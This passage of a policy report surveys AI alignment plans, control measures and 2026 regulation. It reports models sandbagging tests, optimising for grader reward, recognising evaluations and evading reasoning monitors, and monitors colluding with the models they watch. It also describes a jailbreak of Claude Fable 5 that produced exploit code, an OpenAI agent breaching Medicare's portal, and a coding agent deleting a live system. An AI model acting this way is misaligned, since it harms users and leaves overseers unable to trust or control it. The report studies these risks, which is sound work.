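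Irving explains more clearly why he expects no early answer in an interview summarised by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026), *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*. All the evidence so far comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models overtake their supervisors, which is where today's experiments stop being informative. He gives a small example from about 2022, when his team at DeepMind had a model that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it still behaved properly on factual questions but wrote horrible racist poems.

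The team could see that failure because anyone can read a poem. Developers also notice when a model is less capable than they hoped, and they try again. If a model is misaligned and good at hiding it, they won't know they need to try again, and a serious enough failure would leave them no chance to do so.

### DeepMind's two lines of defence

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind plans to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the dangers into misuse, misalignment, honest mistakes by the AI, and structural risks, which arise between many people, organisations and systems without any single one being at fault. The paper deals only with misuse and misalignment. Gradual disempowerment is a structural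 risk, so the plan would not address it even if it fully succeeded.

The plan addresses misuse with the kinds of tests and safeguards that company safety frameworks already require, but its approach to misalignment is more ambitious.

The first line of defence is to try to give the model the right goals. Developers start by using AI to improve their own judgement, for example by rewarding a second copy of the model for pointing out flaws in the first copy's work. Ideally, their verdict on an answer would be as good as that of a person who understood every reason behind it and had unlimited time to reflect. They then train the model on these verdicts. Finally, they search for unusual situations in which the model still behaves badly and add those to its training, since it may behave well only in the kinds of situation it was trained on.

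The second line of defence is meant to work even if the first has failed. Engineers treat the model as they would an employee who might be a spy. They give it only the permissions it needs, log what it does and limit what it can reach. A monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one. Developers also have to be careful how they use the monitors' alerts, because a model trained to avoid triggering them may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

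Shah and colleagues explicitly assume that no fundamental obstacle would hold AI at the human level. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour methods developers can add to existing training at short notice over theories that may not be ready. They also think automated research could speed up progress dramatically.

Their most important assumption is "approximate continuity", which means that general ability will not jump by a large amount when developers add only a little more computing power and research effort. If this holds, working on each model is reasonable practice for the next, and developers can prepare for the next few generations and leave later ones until they are closer.

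However, the assumption does not limit how quickly generations follow one another. If automated research produced five generations in a year, each might be only modestly more capable than the last, but a safety team would have about ten weeks to study one before the next arrived. Shah and colleagues recognise this and expect that AI may then have to take on more of the safety work.

A year later, the plan had moved closer to present-day products. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that their team at DeepMind used to prefer conceptual methods that might work for superintelligence, and avoided the immediate priorities of Gemini, the company's main model. They now put more effort into aligning Gemini. They think current models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for progress to carry over, and they want to be ready if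 near-future models do that research. The change makes sense if time is short, but it makes the plan depend more on AI advancing without sudden jumps.

Some of the team's findings are discouraging for the first line of defence. In one study, people checked facts much better when AI gave them evidence. When it also gave its reasoning and confidence, they tended to trust it too much, and their accuracy fell. The team also moved most of its research on models' internal workings away from sparse autoencoders, a once-favoured technique, after mainly negative results.

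The second line currently depends heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. Shah and Farquhar argue that this reasoning is informative on hard tasks because a model can't solve them without writing out its steps. Monitors would lose this information if developers built models that reason without words. The team has published a separate plan for controlling such models, and that plan would have to rely more on monitoring their actions.

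### The dispute over whether this is a roadmap

Shah and colleagues call their paper a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution". It leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work. When Rohin Shah, who leads the team, wrote about its work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter picked out that phrase. The commenter thought that methods such as training, monitoring and access control could not contain a superintelligence, and asked whether DeepMind had any plan for a misaligned one.

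Shah replied that it made no sense to "have a plan" as people on the forum used the phrase. Speaking for himself rather than the company, he said his approach was to forecast abilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He has said elsewhere that he usually looks between three months and five years ahead, and that it would be hubris to claim to have identified every problem superintelligence will bring. He told the critic that the phrase about novel risks was meant to cover dangers other than misalignment. He thought the two lines of defence, mainly the first, could extend to superintelligence, though he expected surprises.

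The critic answered that large and important projects normally have a roadmap, and offered odds of ten to one that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had early outlines of what to try. The critic added that if DeepMind had nothing similar for superintelligence, its safety team should say so loudly, so that the company's leaders knew. Shah said that his experience of big projects was different, and that start-ups, which also attempt new things, aren't advised to make such plans. He also said that if a roadmap meant a list of core problems with plausible solutions to try, the paper was already one. The critic had not read the whole paper and was relying partly on an AI summary.

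Shah has a good case on the meaning of the word, because the paper names the main technical problems and proposes ways to attack each. It isn't a roadmap in the stricter sense, which would specify which events trigger which actions, who decides, and what happens after a failure. It gives no level of ability at which DeepMind would stop, and no fallback if both lines of defence fail.

The historical comparison supports both of them. President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, but NASA did not settle on how to get there until July 1962. The Manhattan Project gave up its first design for a plutonium bomb in 1944 and reorganised its laboratory around another. Both projects had plans and changed them as they learned more. They could learn from failures because people survived to correct the mistakes. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, for example, engineers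 redesigned the spacecraft.

They disagree mainly about how much tests on weaker AIs can show about stronger ones. Shah accepts that methods must at some point work on an AI that could take over, after developers have tested them only on AIs that couldn't. He argues that this step is much smaller than the distance from Gemini 3 to superintelligence, because developers will already have dealt with the AIs in between. His argument is persuasive if developers check carefully at each stage and can stop when a check fails, but less so if a model can hide its abilities or if competition leaves no time for checking.

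Shah and Irving also disagree about how likely training is to produce a model that seeks power. Shah expects developers to reward models for tasks lasting a week or a month at most. A model trained that way might learn to cheat for a high score at the end of the week, but a plan to take over the world needs a much longer-term goal. Irving finds little reassurance in short tasks, because a model can build a long plan from many short ones. He also expects that making a model better at planning will strengthen the resource-gathering tendency that Omohundro and Bostrom warned about.

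A forum user who welcomed the paper when it came out thought that DeepMind's safety team was already producing good plans, but that the company's leaders were less willing to accept even moderately costly safety measures, a problem that a better document would not fix.

### Handing alignment research to AI

If AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more powerful, safety research may keep pace only if AI speeds it up too. OpenAI has pursued automated alignment research as a central aim since at least 2022. Shah and colleagues would use it to speed up their work when feasible, but don't treat it as the goal. Every leading company's plan includes some form of it. According to Irving, the companies all combine training models to have good character, using increasingly capable models to help supervise their successors, and a lot of monitoring. He thinks this could work, but that nobody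 has a strong argument that it will.

The difficulty with using AI to do safety research is that people need a trustworthy AI to learn how to make AI trustworthy. The usual answer is to start with models that are too weak to deceive anyone, or that people watch closely, and to check their results before applying them to the next generation. That generation then helps with the research for the one after it. This works only if people catch every serious error before they build on it, including errors that a model planted deliberately.

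This could go wrong even if the models aren't malicious. They learn to produce work that people approve of, and in a field with few clear answers, a persuasive paper can win approval without being right. A computer can check a proof and a programmer can run code, but nobody can test today whether a training method will still work on a much more capable model. Irving hopes to avoid part of this problem by concentrating on theory, where models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. But the usefulness of a proof depends on how well its assumptions describe real AI systems, and someone still has to judge that.

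The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The alignment roadmap published with it roughly estimates how far safety research might lag behind ordinary AI research. In one calculation, if AI speeds up the labour in ordinary AI research by a factor of x, it speeds up safety labour by a factor of x<sup>0.6</sup>. Safety labour would then run at about 1.9 times its normal speed when ordinary research labour runs at 3 times, and at only about 5 times when ordinary research labour runs at 15 times. The exponent is a guess, but safety would lag for any value below 1. There is good reason to expect such a value, because results in safety research are harder to check and models tend to be worse at work that is hard to check.

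During a pause, only the speed of safety research matters. A three-month pause at 1.9 times the normal speed yields about six months' worth of safety labour, and the same pause at 5 times the normal speed yields fifteen. A company that can take only one short pause therefore gets more safety research done by waiting until its AI is more capable, but it also takes more risk in the meantime.

### When to scale, stop and hand over

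The alignment roadmap, presented as a very rough draft, addresses this trade-off with a sequence of steps. Most of it concerns a harder situation than the one in *AI 2040*. In that harder situation, no agreement between governments provides extra years, and a responsible company leads its competitors by between one and twelve months. The company's leaders are willing to use several months of that lead for safety work, but not to lose the race.

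| Phase | When it starts | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Already under way | Develops tests and safeguards while its models can't yet cause an existential catastrophe directly |
| Scaling under control | AI triples the speed of research labour, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job | Keeps training stronger models, monitors them closely and puts them to work on safety |
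| Pause | AI is capable enough to take over AI and safety research, if it could be trusted | Stops raising general ability and spends most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy |
| After the handover | Tests suggest that the AI is trustworthy and competent enough | Lets the AI design its successors, deal with outside threats and make strategic decisions |

While scaling, the company should worry most that a misaligned model will secretly plant its own goals in the model it is helping to build. Sabotage of safety research ranks second, and political influence inside the company third. Escape onto the internet ranks only fourth, because most of the computing power useful to an AI is already in the company's data centres.

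The default timing of the pause has exceptions. A company with a long lead could stop earlier and still have time to stop again later. One whose models foreign spies can easily steal might do best to match China's pace throughout, since its advances would mostly speed up China's. A company could also continue past the usual stopping point if it had a method that reliably prevented deception in stronger models, or if it could control those models and they did much better safety research. The writers doubt the second case, because stronger models would not help much if people had to slow them down to understand their work.

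The roadmap includes a handover that many readers will see as the failure the plan is supposed to prevent, on the grounds that human managers would be too slow by then. It argues that if companies insisted on keeping people in charge, those people would end up approving decisions they didn't understand, which would be a handover without any preparation. It recommends that the company measure when it is approaching that point and decide deliberately. It also recommends an AI that follows instructions from a proper authority and doesn't resist correction, so that people keep some ability to change course.

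The AI would also have to pass on its good qualities. If each generation had a 99% chance of making a successor as trustworthy as itself, the chance of that trustworthiness lasting 50 generations would be only about 61%. The roadmap therefore depends on the first AI in charge being good enough to make its successors wiser and better aligned than itself, so that errors shrink over time instead of accumulating, but nobody knows how to test for that in advance.

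Unlike DeepMind's paper, the roadmap covers what to do if things go wrong. A company that caught its AI plotting should reconsider how it uses the system, tell the public, keep records that sceptics could verify, and press governments to slow AI development. It should hesitate before training the behaviour away, since that may only teach the AI not to get caught. If alignment looked too hard, the company could use AI that is still controllable to develop detailed computer copies of human brains, which could work at AI speed. A very tentative estimate puts this at three to five years, far longer than the lead the plan assumes. Alternatively, the company could stop scaling, let others overtake it, and give them any safety methods it had found.

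Even after a successful handover, competitors might build something dangerous. The AI could share its alignment methods with them if using the methods took few enough resources, advance faster than they do, or support regulation that stopped them. The roadmap's other possibilities include sabotage and even a takeover of the world by the leading company, which could make an extreme concentration of power permanent.

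The writers expect real companies to behave much less sensibly than the plan calls for, and they say that even if a company followed it, the most likely result is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI. They offer the plan as the best use of a few months and would much prefer to have years.

### One safety case, link by link

Before each step in such a plan, someone has to decide whether the AI is safe enough to continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. The simplest safety case for misaligned AI is that the model couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. The example below applies Shah and colleagues' outline of such an argument to a concrete setting.

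| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Over the next three months, this model can't cause severe harm by secretly sabotaging research inside the company |
| Argument | To do so, it would have to understand its situation, see that hiding its goals would pay, and act without the monitors noticing. It isn't capable of the last |
| Evidence | It fails tests of stealth, even after extra training to bring out hidden ability, and its scores fit the trend of earlier models |
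| Weakest link | It may have failed the tests on purpose |

Researchers call deliberate failure "sandbagging", and some models have already done it in simple tests that gave them a reason to. A misaligned model that wanted people to trust it with more work would also have a reason. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to uncover its real ability without the password. Training it on expert solutions often worked, even for abilities the solutions did not cover. That supports the evidence in the table, but the researchers had trained the model to hide its ability, and a model with its own reasons to hide might be harder to expose.

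The argument also stops holding as models improve. According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving's essay names four skills that an AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning with other AI agents. Companies train models in similar skills because those skills are useful. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, so it is hard to argue that the best models can't hack.

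A developer then has to switch to a control argument, which is that people would notice and stop a harmful act in time. The strength of this argument depends on what people do after they first catch the model. Suppose monitors catch 99% of sabotage attempts and one missed attempt is enough for a disaster. If people shut the model down the first time they catch it, the chance of disaster is 1%. If they patch the problem and carry on each time, and the model makes 100 attempts, the chance is about 63%. The alignment roadmap warns of this second case, in which a company keeps catching its models misbehaving but may have to keep using them. The real catch rate could also be lower than 99% if the monitors are AI models that cooperate with the one they watch.

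Two other kinds of argument would suit more capable AI better. The first is that the training process rewarded only the intended goals, which requires showing that training covered every situation that matters. The second would rest on understanding the finished model well enough to rule out harmful behaviour, which Shah and colleagues consider far out of reach.

### What experiments found in 2026

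Researchers can at least begin to measure whether good training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it in fictional dilemmas of its own, where its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

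This is the year's most encouraging result for the first line of defence, because giving advice and acting on one's own are quite different. It also shows that test scores can mislead, since a developer who looked only at the test would have thought that direct training worked well. The experiments used older models whose behaviour people could still judge, so they provide little evidence about AI that its judges can't follow.

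Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because some kinds of training carried over in the experiments and others didn't. Developers still lack a theory for predicting which kinds will. A company relying on character training for a superintelligence would be betting that its method would carry over.

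*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) examines what a model is trying to do when it behaves well. This is usually impossible to tell, because the behaviour that pleases users also earns a high score in training. To separate the two, the researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader wanted.

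Reinforcement learning would produce this result if it teaches a model to optimize for high scores rather than do the task. The run included no safety training, so a finished product might behave better, and one run of one model can't show that the effect is general. If the effect is widespread, it weakens most other evidence, because a model that optimizes for high scores will do well on a safety test for the same reason it does well on any other test.

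Such a model would also benefit from recognising tests, and models are getting better at it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Shah and Farquhar found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it noticed a test, because it thought the test was about strategic skill. Whether noticing a test makes behaviour better or worse, the results may not show how a model behaves outside tests.

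Tests provide less evidence about a model's behaviour if the model can tell it is being tested. If a model commits no sabotage in 1,000 realistic tests, its developer can be 95% confident that it sabotages fewer than about 0.3% of similar tasks, which still allows up to about 3,000 incidents in a million tasks. But if the model recognised 900 of those tests and behaved well in them because it was being tested, only the other 100 count as evidence, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognised all 1,000 and behaved well for that reason, the tests set no limit.

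DeepMind's team tries to avoid the problem by building tests from real situations its models have worked in. Shah and Farquhar expect these tests to catch early and clumsy deception, but probably not a very competent deceiver. They write that work on evaluating alignment is usually important or tractable but rarely both.

### Whether a pause would bring answers

Irving wants to pause because he thinks the present evidence can't show whether the companies' plans will work. But a pause wouldn't provide the missing evidence if researchers can learn how superhuman systems behave only by building them. Bostrom makes a similar point when he suggests developing a system quickly and pausing just before deployment, when researchers can study the system itself.

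Irving believes that researchers can learn a good deal earlier. Resolution plans to use mathematics and small-scale experiments to recreate the problems that appear when an AI is more capable than its supervisor. A weak judge overseeing a somewhat stronger model, for instance, is already in that position. He doesn't expect a complete proof of safety, but if a result showed that one family of methods fails under a particular obstacle, companies would know what to abandon, and the result might justify slowing down further. The approach directly addresses the problem of applying evidence from weaker models to a superintelligence, but it doesn't eliminate that problem, because it is uncertain whether small models fail in the same way.

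He also thinks a pause would do less economic harm than people fear. Businesses have barely learned to use existing models, and he expects the economy to keep benefiting from those for years, though he admits that stronger models would do more, and more cheaply. Even a few months' pause before an especially dangerous training run would let developers move staff and chips to safety work and choose safer training methods that run two to ten times slower. No company in a close race could accept that slowdown unless its rivals did too.

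## Government powers to inspect, halt and respond

A government can impose the same delay on every developer in its territory, which no company can do to its rivals. To use that power well, officials need to know what developers are building, have legal authority to stop a dangerous system, and have a rehearsed emergency plan. By late 2026, several governments required developers to report on their own work, but few had clear authority to stop a model, and emergency planning was even weaker.

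### What developers must disclose

California, New York and the European Union have detailed disclosure rules for the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
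| What they disclose | A safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | A safety framework and serious incidents | A safety framework, a report on each model and serious incidents, all sent to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
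| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

California's law makes some voluntary promises binding, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework. The company can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are also small for the largest developers. A $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, whereas Europe's maximum fine would cost it $1.5 billion.

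State officials depend mostly on what companies report about themselves, since neither state law gives them a general right to test a model. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a company, test its models, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Meta declined to sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, but the company must still comply with the Act.

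Europe's powers mainly cover models that companies offer in the EU. An American developer could use a much stronger model in-house to speed up its research, and the AI Office might have no authority over that model until the company released it. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but these, like Anthropic's Risk Reports, can soon be out of date.

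Because these laws base their thresholds on the amount of computation used in training, they will miss increasingly capable models as algorithms improve, unless lawmakers lower the thresholds.

The US federal government has mostly asked for cooperation. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order giving agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for contact with developers before they release a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* adds that three agencies must develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models specifically to pass the tests, but it prevents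 outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies equally.

Congress has several proposals for compulsory rules. The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A day after that report, Roll Call reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

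A federal law can override state laws immediately, but tests for loss of control may take years to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns of a gap in which the state rules are gone and the federal ones can't yet work. Congress could avoid this by keeping state rules in force until the federal tests are ready.

China regulates AI mostly as a service to the public. Under rules from 2023, a company whose generative AI could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Research that a company doesn't offer to the public is exempt, so China's rules have much the same gap as Europe's. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report serious cybersecurity incidents, and most other network operators have had four. These deadlines are much shorter than California's, but they don't cover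 misbehaving AI in general. Chinese law also hasn't led companies to publish their safety plans, and the Future of Life Institute found in July that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework.

### Who writes the tests

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a particular danger when those companies have most of the expertise. OpenAI supports the California and New York laws and a similar bill in Illinois. Lehane said in September that it also wants compulsory federal rules that apply only to the few companies at the frontier. Such rules would spare small firms, and it's hard to see how they alone would entrench the leaders.

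OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The blueprint also doesn't define "severe risk", and it has CAISI develop important measurements together with the companies whose models it would evaluate.

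Anthropic accepts a stronger regulator that could block or reverse a release. It has also offered to place staff alongside government evaluators and supply computing power for their tests. Officials may need this help, since few have worked on models of this kind, but they may also find it harder to fail a company whose staff and computing power they rely on. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would use private organisations to verify developers' work. A federal auditor would report every year on whether those organisations remained independent of the AI industry (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

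### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a leading model off the market for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given selected cyber-defence organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the company received a Commerce Department order covering both.

The department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Future of Life Institute describes the licence requirement as an order to suspend Fable 5, though strictly it did not order a suspension.

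The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require licences for items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

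Neither fits well. The department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power. It is also hard to see how a rule about particular countries could justify a restriction on citizens of every foreign country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's best reply, which is that access to the model might amount to a transfer of technology. Users see only the model's answers, not its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but a foreign laboratory could collect a huge number of answers and train its own model to imitate them. The essay finds this argument doubtful because export rules don't count giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as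 an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

The order also conflicted with the president's own policy. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that his executive order, issued ten days earlier, disclaimed any authority to create licensing requirements for AI models.

The immediate cause was a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop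 nearly all new releases.

Anthropic's account may be right, but the company had a strong interest in finding the problem minor, and the government published no evidence of its own. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that private, one-off orders like this leave the industry and the public unable to tell what the threat is. Companies also can't tell what they need to fix.

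On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted American organisations. It withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, a lasting drawback for users.

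No court decided whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned. The department could therefore issue a similar order again without knowing whether it would survive a challenge. It may not need an order, though. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed without a comparable order.

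The suspension showed that a company can withdraw a model worldwide within hours. But it cut off customers without stopping development. Anthropic's American staff could keep using both models and training stronger ones, so a similar order would do little about the dangers of automated AI research. The suspension also took a useful tool from people defending computer networks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban included cyber defenders at international partners.

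### A lawful way to stop a model

The Institute for Law & AI considers it a serious problem that the government used legally questionable powers, written without advanced AI in mind, and gave the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to fix this quickly. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is open, fair and based on technical facts.

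Two bills from July 2026 would create emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a catastrophe is imminent. The AI Kill Switch Act would give its emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with over $100 million worth of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. These companies would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off its users and shut it down completely.

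Under the bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company that defied a shutdown order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company covered, the maximum daily fine is at least as much as it earns from the model in two weeks. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, it is only about 15% of daily revenue, so the company might decide it could afford to pay and delay shutting down. To be sure of stopping such a company, the government would also need a way to cut off its data centres.

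Officials could misuse such powers too, and American officials have already punished an AI company for criticising them. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to use emergency law to make it provide its services without restrictions. On 27 February the president ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside their military work.

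The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. According to the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures. The judge found no sign that officials genuinely feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with the company and later discussed working with it on Mythos.

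Some commentators suspected that the Fable order, issued while this case was under way, had a similar motive. The later request to OpenAI is some evidence against that, and nobody has shown that the motive was political. The suspicion is still harmful, because companies and the public are less likely to trust a warning from a government with this record. The case also bears on existential risk, because a government that could shut down any AI company might use the threat to obtain obedient AI for surveillance, which would bring an extreme concentration of power closer.

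These dangers don't rule out giving a government the power to stop a model. The United States had no dedicated law for this in 2026, but officials still found ways to act. A law could require published criteria and a written reason for each order. It could also let an order take effect immediately but expire after, say, two weeks unless a judge confirmed it. Officials could then act quickly in an emergency, and a company wouldn't have to wait six months for a judgment, as Anthropic did.

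### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Unlike the other bills, it has a clear end state, and it doesn't depend on officials recognising a dangerous model in time.

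The main objection is that the ban would cover too much, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) argues in its headline. Defining precursors broadly would outlaw useful products, but under a narrow definition a company could legally come very close to superintelligence, and a small further advance might then produce it before anyone noticed.

A permanent ban would also give up whatever a safe superintelligence could achieve. The size of that loss depends on what weaker AI can do, especially whether it could help find the same life-lengthening treatments. A ban in one country could move development elsewhere. To enforce a ban, inspectors would need far more access to laboratories than any American law now gives them.

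In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. This would target the step most likely to make AI advance faster than institutions can respond. But AI already does part of this research, so the law would have to set a limit on how much it can do. Lehane writes that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. If the law banned only that, a company could comply by keeping a few people nominally in charge.

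### When something goes wrong

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

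The delay was at least two months, and the disclosure laws in force would probably not have prevented it. California mostly defines a reportable incident by death, injury or a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. A company that did have to report would notify California, not Australia, and European reports go to the AI Office. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover loss of control and cases in which a model sabotages a shutdown or hides an ability, even if nobody was hurt, but the reports would go to the US government.

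OpenAI has since proposed a rule that fits the Medicare case much better. If a model gets around another organisation's security without permission and gains significant access to its protected systems or data, the developer would have to promptly notify that organisation in writing. The rule should replace "promptly" with a specific time limit, like the 15 minutes that American nuclear operators have.

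Mandatory reporting can also have a perverse effect. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* points out that reported escapes would fall even if a developer's training merely taught a model to hide its attempts. Aviation regulators faced a related problem because pilots had reason to hide their mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them, and receive some protection from penalties in return. A similar arrangement might encourage AI companies to be more open about minor incidents, but should not excuse them from telling the victims.

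### Noticing a loss of control

Reporting deadlines start only when the developer knows about an incident. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined in *Signals in the Noise* whether outsiders could detect a loss of control themselves. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and intelligence gathering, and considered two situations. In one, an AI agent escapes and acquires resources on its own. In the other, an organisation deliberately gives an agent access to its systems, and the agent goes beyond what people intended.

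Existing AI can cause the second kind of failure. In December 2025 Amazon's cloud division gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, and the service was down for 13 hours. Bollinger and colleagues also warn of something like gradual disempowerment within a single organisation, as people check a useful agent's work less and less carefully.

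Monitors could look for conversations in which users report deceptive behaviour, agents that do far more than a task requires, and sophisticated hacking for a trivial goal. The most promising clue to an escaped agent is its need for computing power. A highly capable model uses powerful chips whenever it reasons, and a few cloud companies run most of those chips. Unusual traffic to those companies could therefore reveal an unauthorised agent.

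This evidence is harder to get than it sounds. Bollinger and colleagues argue that monitors could start without help from AI developers or intelligence agencies, but they rate a model copying itself as difficult to detect unless regulators provide access to private data. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's computers leaves few public traces. No loss of control has been confirmed, so nobody has tested the methods on one, and public information alone can't provide a reliable real-time alarm. The researchers recommend an international monitor funded from outside the industry. It would be most useful with a legal right to cloud companies' records, though that right would need strict limits to keep the monitor from becoming a surveillance system.

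### Who would respond

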